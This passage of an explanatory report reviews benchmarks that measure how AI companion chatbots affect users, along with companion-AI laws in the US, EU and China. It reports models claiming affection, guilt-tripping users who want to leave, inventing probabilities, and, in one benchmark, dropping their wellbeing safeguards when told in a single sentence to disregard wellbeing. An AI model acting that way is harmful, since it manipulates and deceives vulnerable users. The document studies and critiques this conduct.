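INTIMA is a benchmark, or fixed set of tests for comparing models, that researchers at the AI company Hugging Face released in 2025. Its 368 prompts are based on what people write about AI companions. It scores whether a reply reinforces companionship, for example by claiming affection, or maintains boundaries, for example by mentioning that the model isn't human. All the models tested reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries. Developers can use the benchmark to see how a model behaves, but a reply that reinforces companionship isn't necessarily harmful.

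HumaneBench, from the organisation Building Humane Technology, uses 800 scenarios to test whether models respect users' attention, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. It tests each model with its normal settings, when told to put wellbeing first, and when told to disregard it. About two-thirds of the models became harmful when told to disregard wellbeing. Companion apps often run on another company's model and add their own instructions, so the model's safeguards offer users little protection if a one-sentence instruction can undo them.

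*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, is the broadest collection, with 809 measures from 26 benchmarks. The researchers applied these measures to 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations that tested for it, but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of the evaluations that tested for that. Emotional support was among their strengths, while helping users learn for themselves was a common weakness.

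The models differed by 38.6 points in how well they avoided harm, but by only 15.9 points in how helpful they were. A buyer who compares chatbots only on helpfulness would miss the larger difference, in harm avoidance. The rankings also changed with the age of the simulated users and the weight given to each measure, so which model is safest depends partly on the scoring.

More than 80 licensed experts helped develop OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, which covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. This broader coverage is a useful change because most people who seek comfort from a chatbot are not in crisis. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's October system card, includes the benchmark alongside the test with simulated users.

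In ImpactBench, the majority view of experts matched the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, a kappa of 0.667. This agreement supports the judge's assessments of the transcripts, but it doesn't establish that the scores predict effects on people, such as whether users of a high-scoring model will be less lonely in six months.

To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to models with different scores and follow them for months. Kirk and colleagues' trial comes closest, because its models differed in how relationship-seeking they were. A benchmark such as INTIMA would presumably have ranked those models correctly, and the ranking would have predicted who felt sad on Fridays. It would not have predicted wellbeing, which was the same in both groups. A chatbot's companionship score is therefore a reasonable warning sign for attachment, but so far a poor one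 for illness.

### Safeguards that laws require

Some governments now require specific design features. New York's law on AI companions has applied since November 2025. Providers must have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues.

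California's Senate Bill 243, which has applied since January 2026, also requires providers to have a crisis protocol and publish it. If a provider knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. By October 2026, Moen counted two state laws that required a crisis protocol.

The three-hour rules share the weakness of other break reminders. Reminding users that the chatbot is a machine may also do little, because nearly all of them already know this. It could even make an isolated person in distress feel less heard, since people in several experiments felt less heard when a message was labeled as AI.

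Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques materially distort people's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban does not require chatbots to include any particular button or message. A chatbot that begs a user not to log off might distort her behaviour, but losing 40 seconds of sleep would probably not count as significant harm. A regulator would have a stronger case if the same plea kept vulnerable users awake night after night.

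China has the most detailed approach to human-like AI. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Providers would also have to look for signs of extreme emotion and dependence, and have a human take over when a user explicitly mentions suicide. Emotional companions would have to offer an easy exit and not obstruct users who want to leave. The exit rule has better experimental support than the timed reminder. The requirement to detect dependence is more troubling, because providers can meet it only by closely monitoring users' emotions.

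Professional bodies have no such powers, but they influence what clinicians and developers consider acceptable. In November 2025, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory warning people not to use chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for care from a qualified professional. It also asked developers to prevent unhealthy dependence and to protect children and other vulnerable users. The warning is sensible for someone with severe depression who can see a therapist, but less helpful to someone on a six-month waiting list. The trial of Therabot suggests that a carefully supervised chatbot may be better than nothing for people who are waiting.

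### Protection and autonomy

Any safeguard that makes a chatbot colder takes away warmth that some users like. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt more negative towards it afterwards. The figure measures feelings about the model rather than health, but it suggests that coldness can leave a bad impression too. Someone who finally tells a chatbot about a miscarriage and gets a formal paragraph with a phone number may not try again, with a chatbot or with anyone else.

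Adults are normally free to do things that are mildly bad for them, and there is only weak evidence that a friendly chatbot is even mildly bad for most people. If a woman enjoys a chatbot that jokes and calls her "captain", a company needs a better reason to stop it than the chance that she will become attached.

However, her choice deserves less weight where the product has shaped it, or where the company profits from a wish she doesn't have. Guilt trips at bedtime are the clearest case. She has said she wants to leave, so banning them removes nothing she asked for. Similarly, the man with the plant app may want to hear that he will succeed, but that's because he hopes it is true, and a made-up probability gives him no evidence that it is.

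For tone, however, a default that users can change seems better than a ban. A chatbot could start out friendly without claiming to have feelings, and let adults make it more or less affectionate. There is more reason to give teenagers a stricter version, because they have less experience of relationships to compare it with. But the company would then have to know or guess who is a teenager, and a wrong guess would give a teenager the adult version or an adult the stricter one.

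How a company introduces a safeguard also matters. Replika's abrupt removal of erotic role-play left many users grieving. A company that wants to make an existing companion less affectionate could announce the change weeks ahead, explain it, and let users save their conversations and say goodbye.
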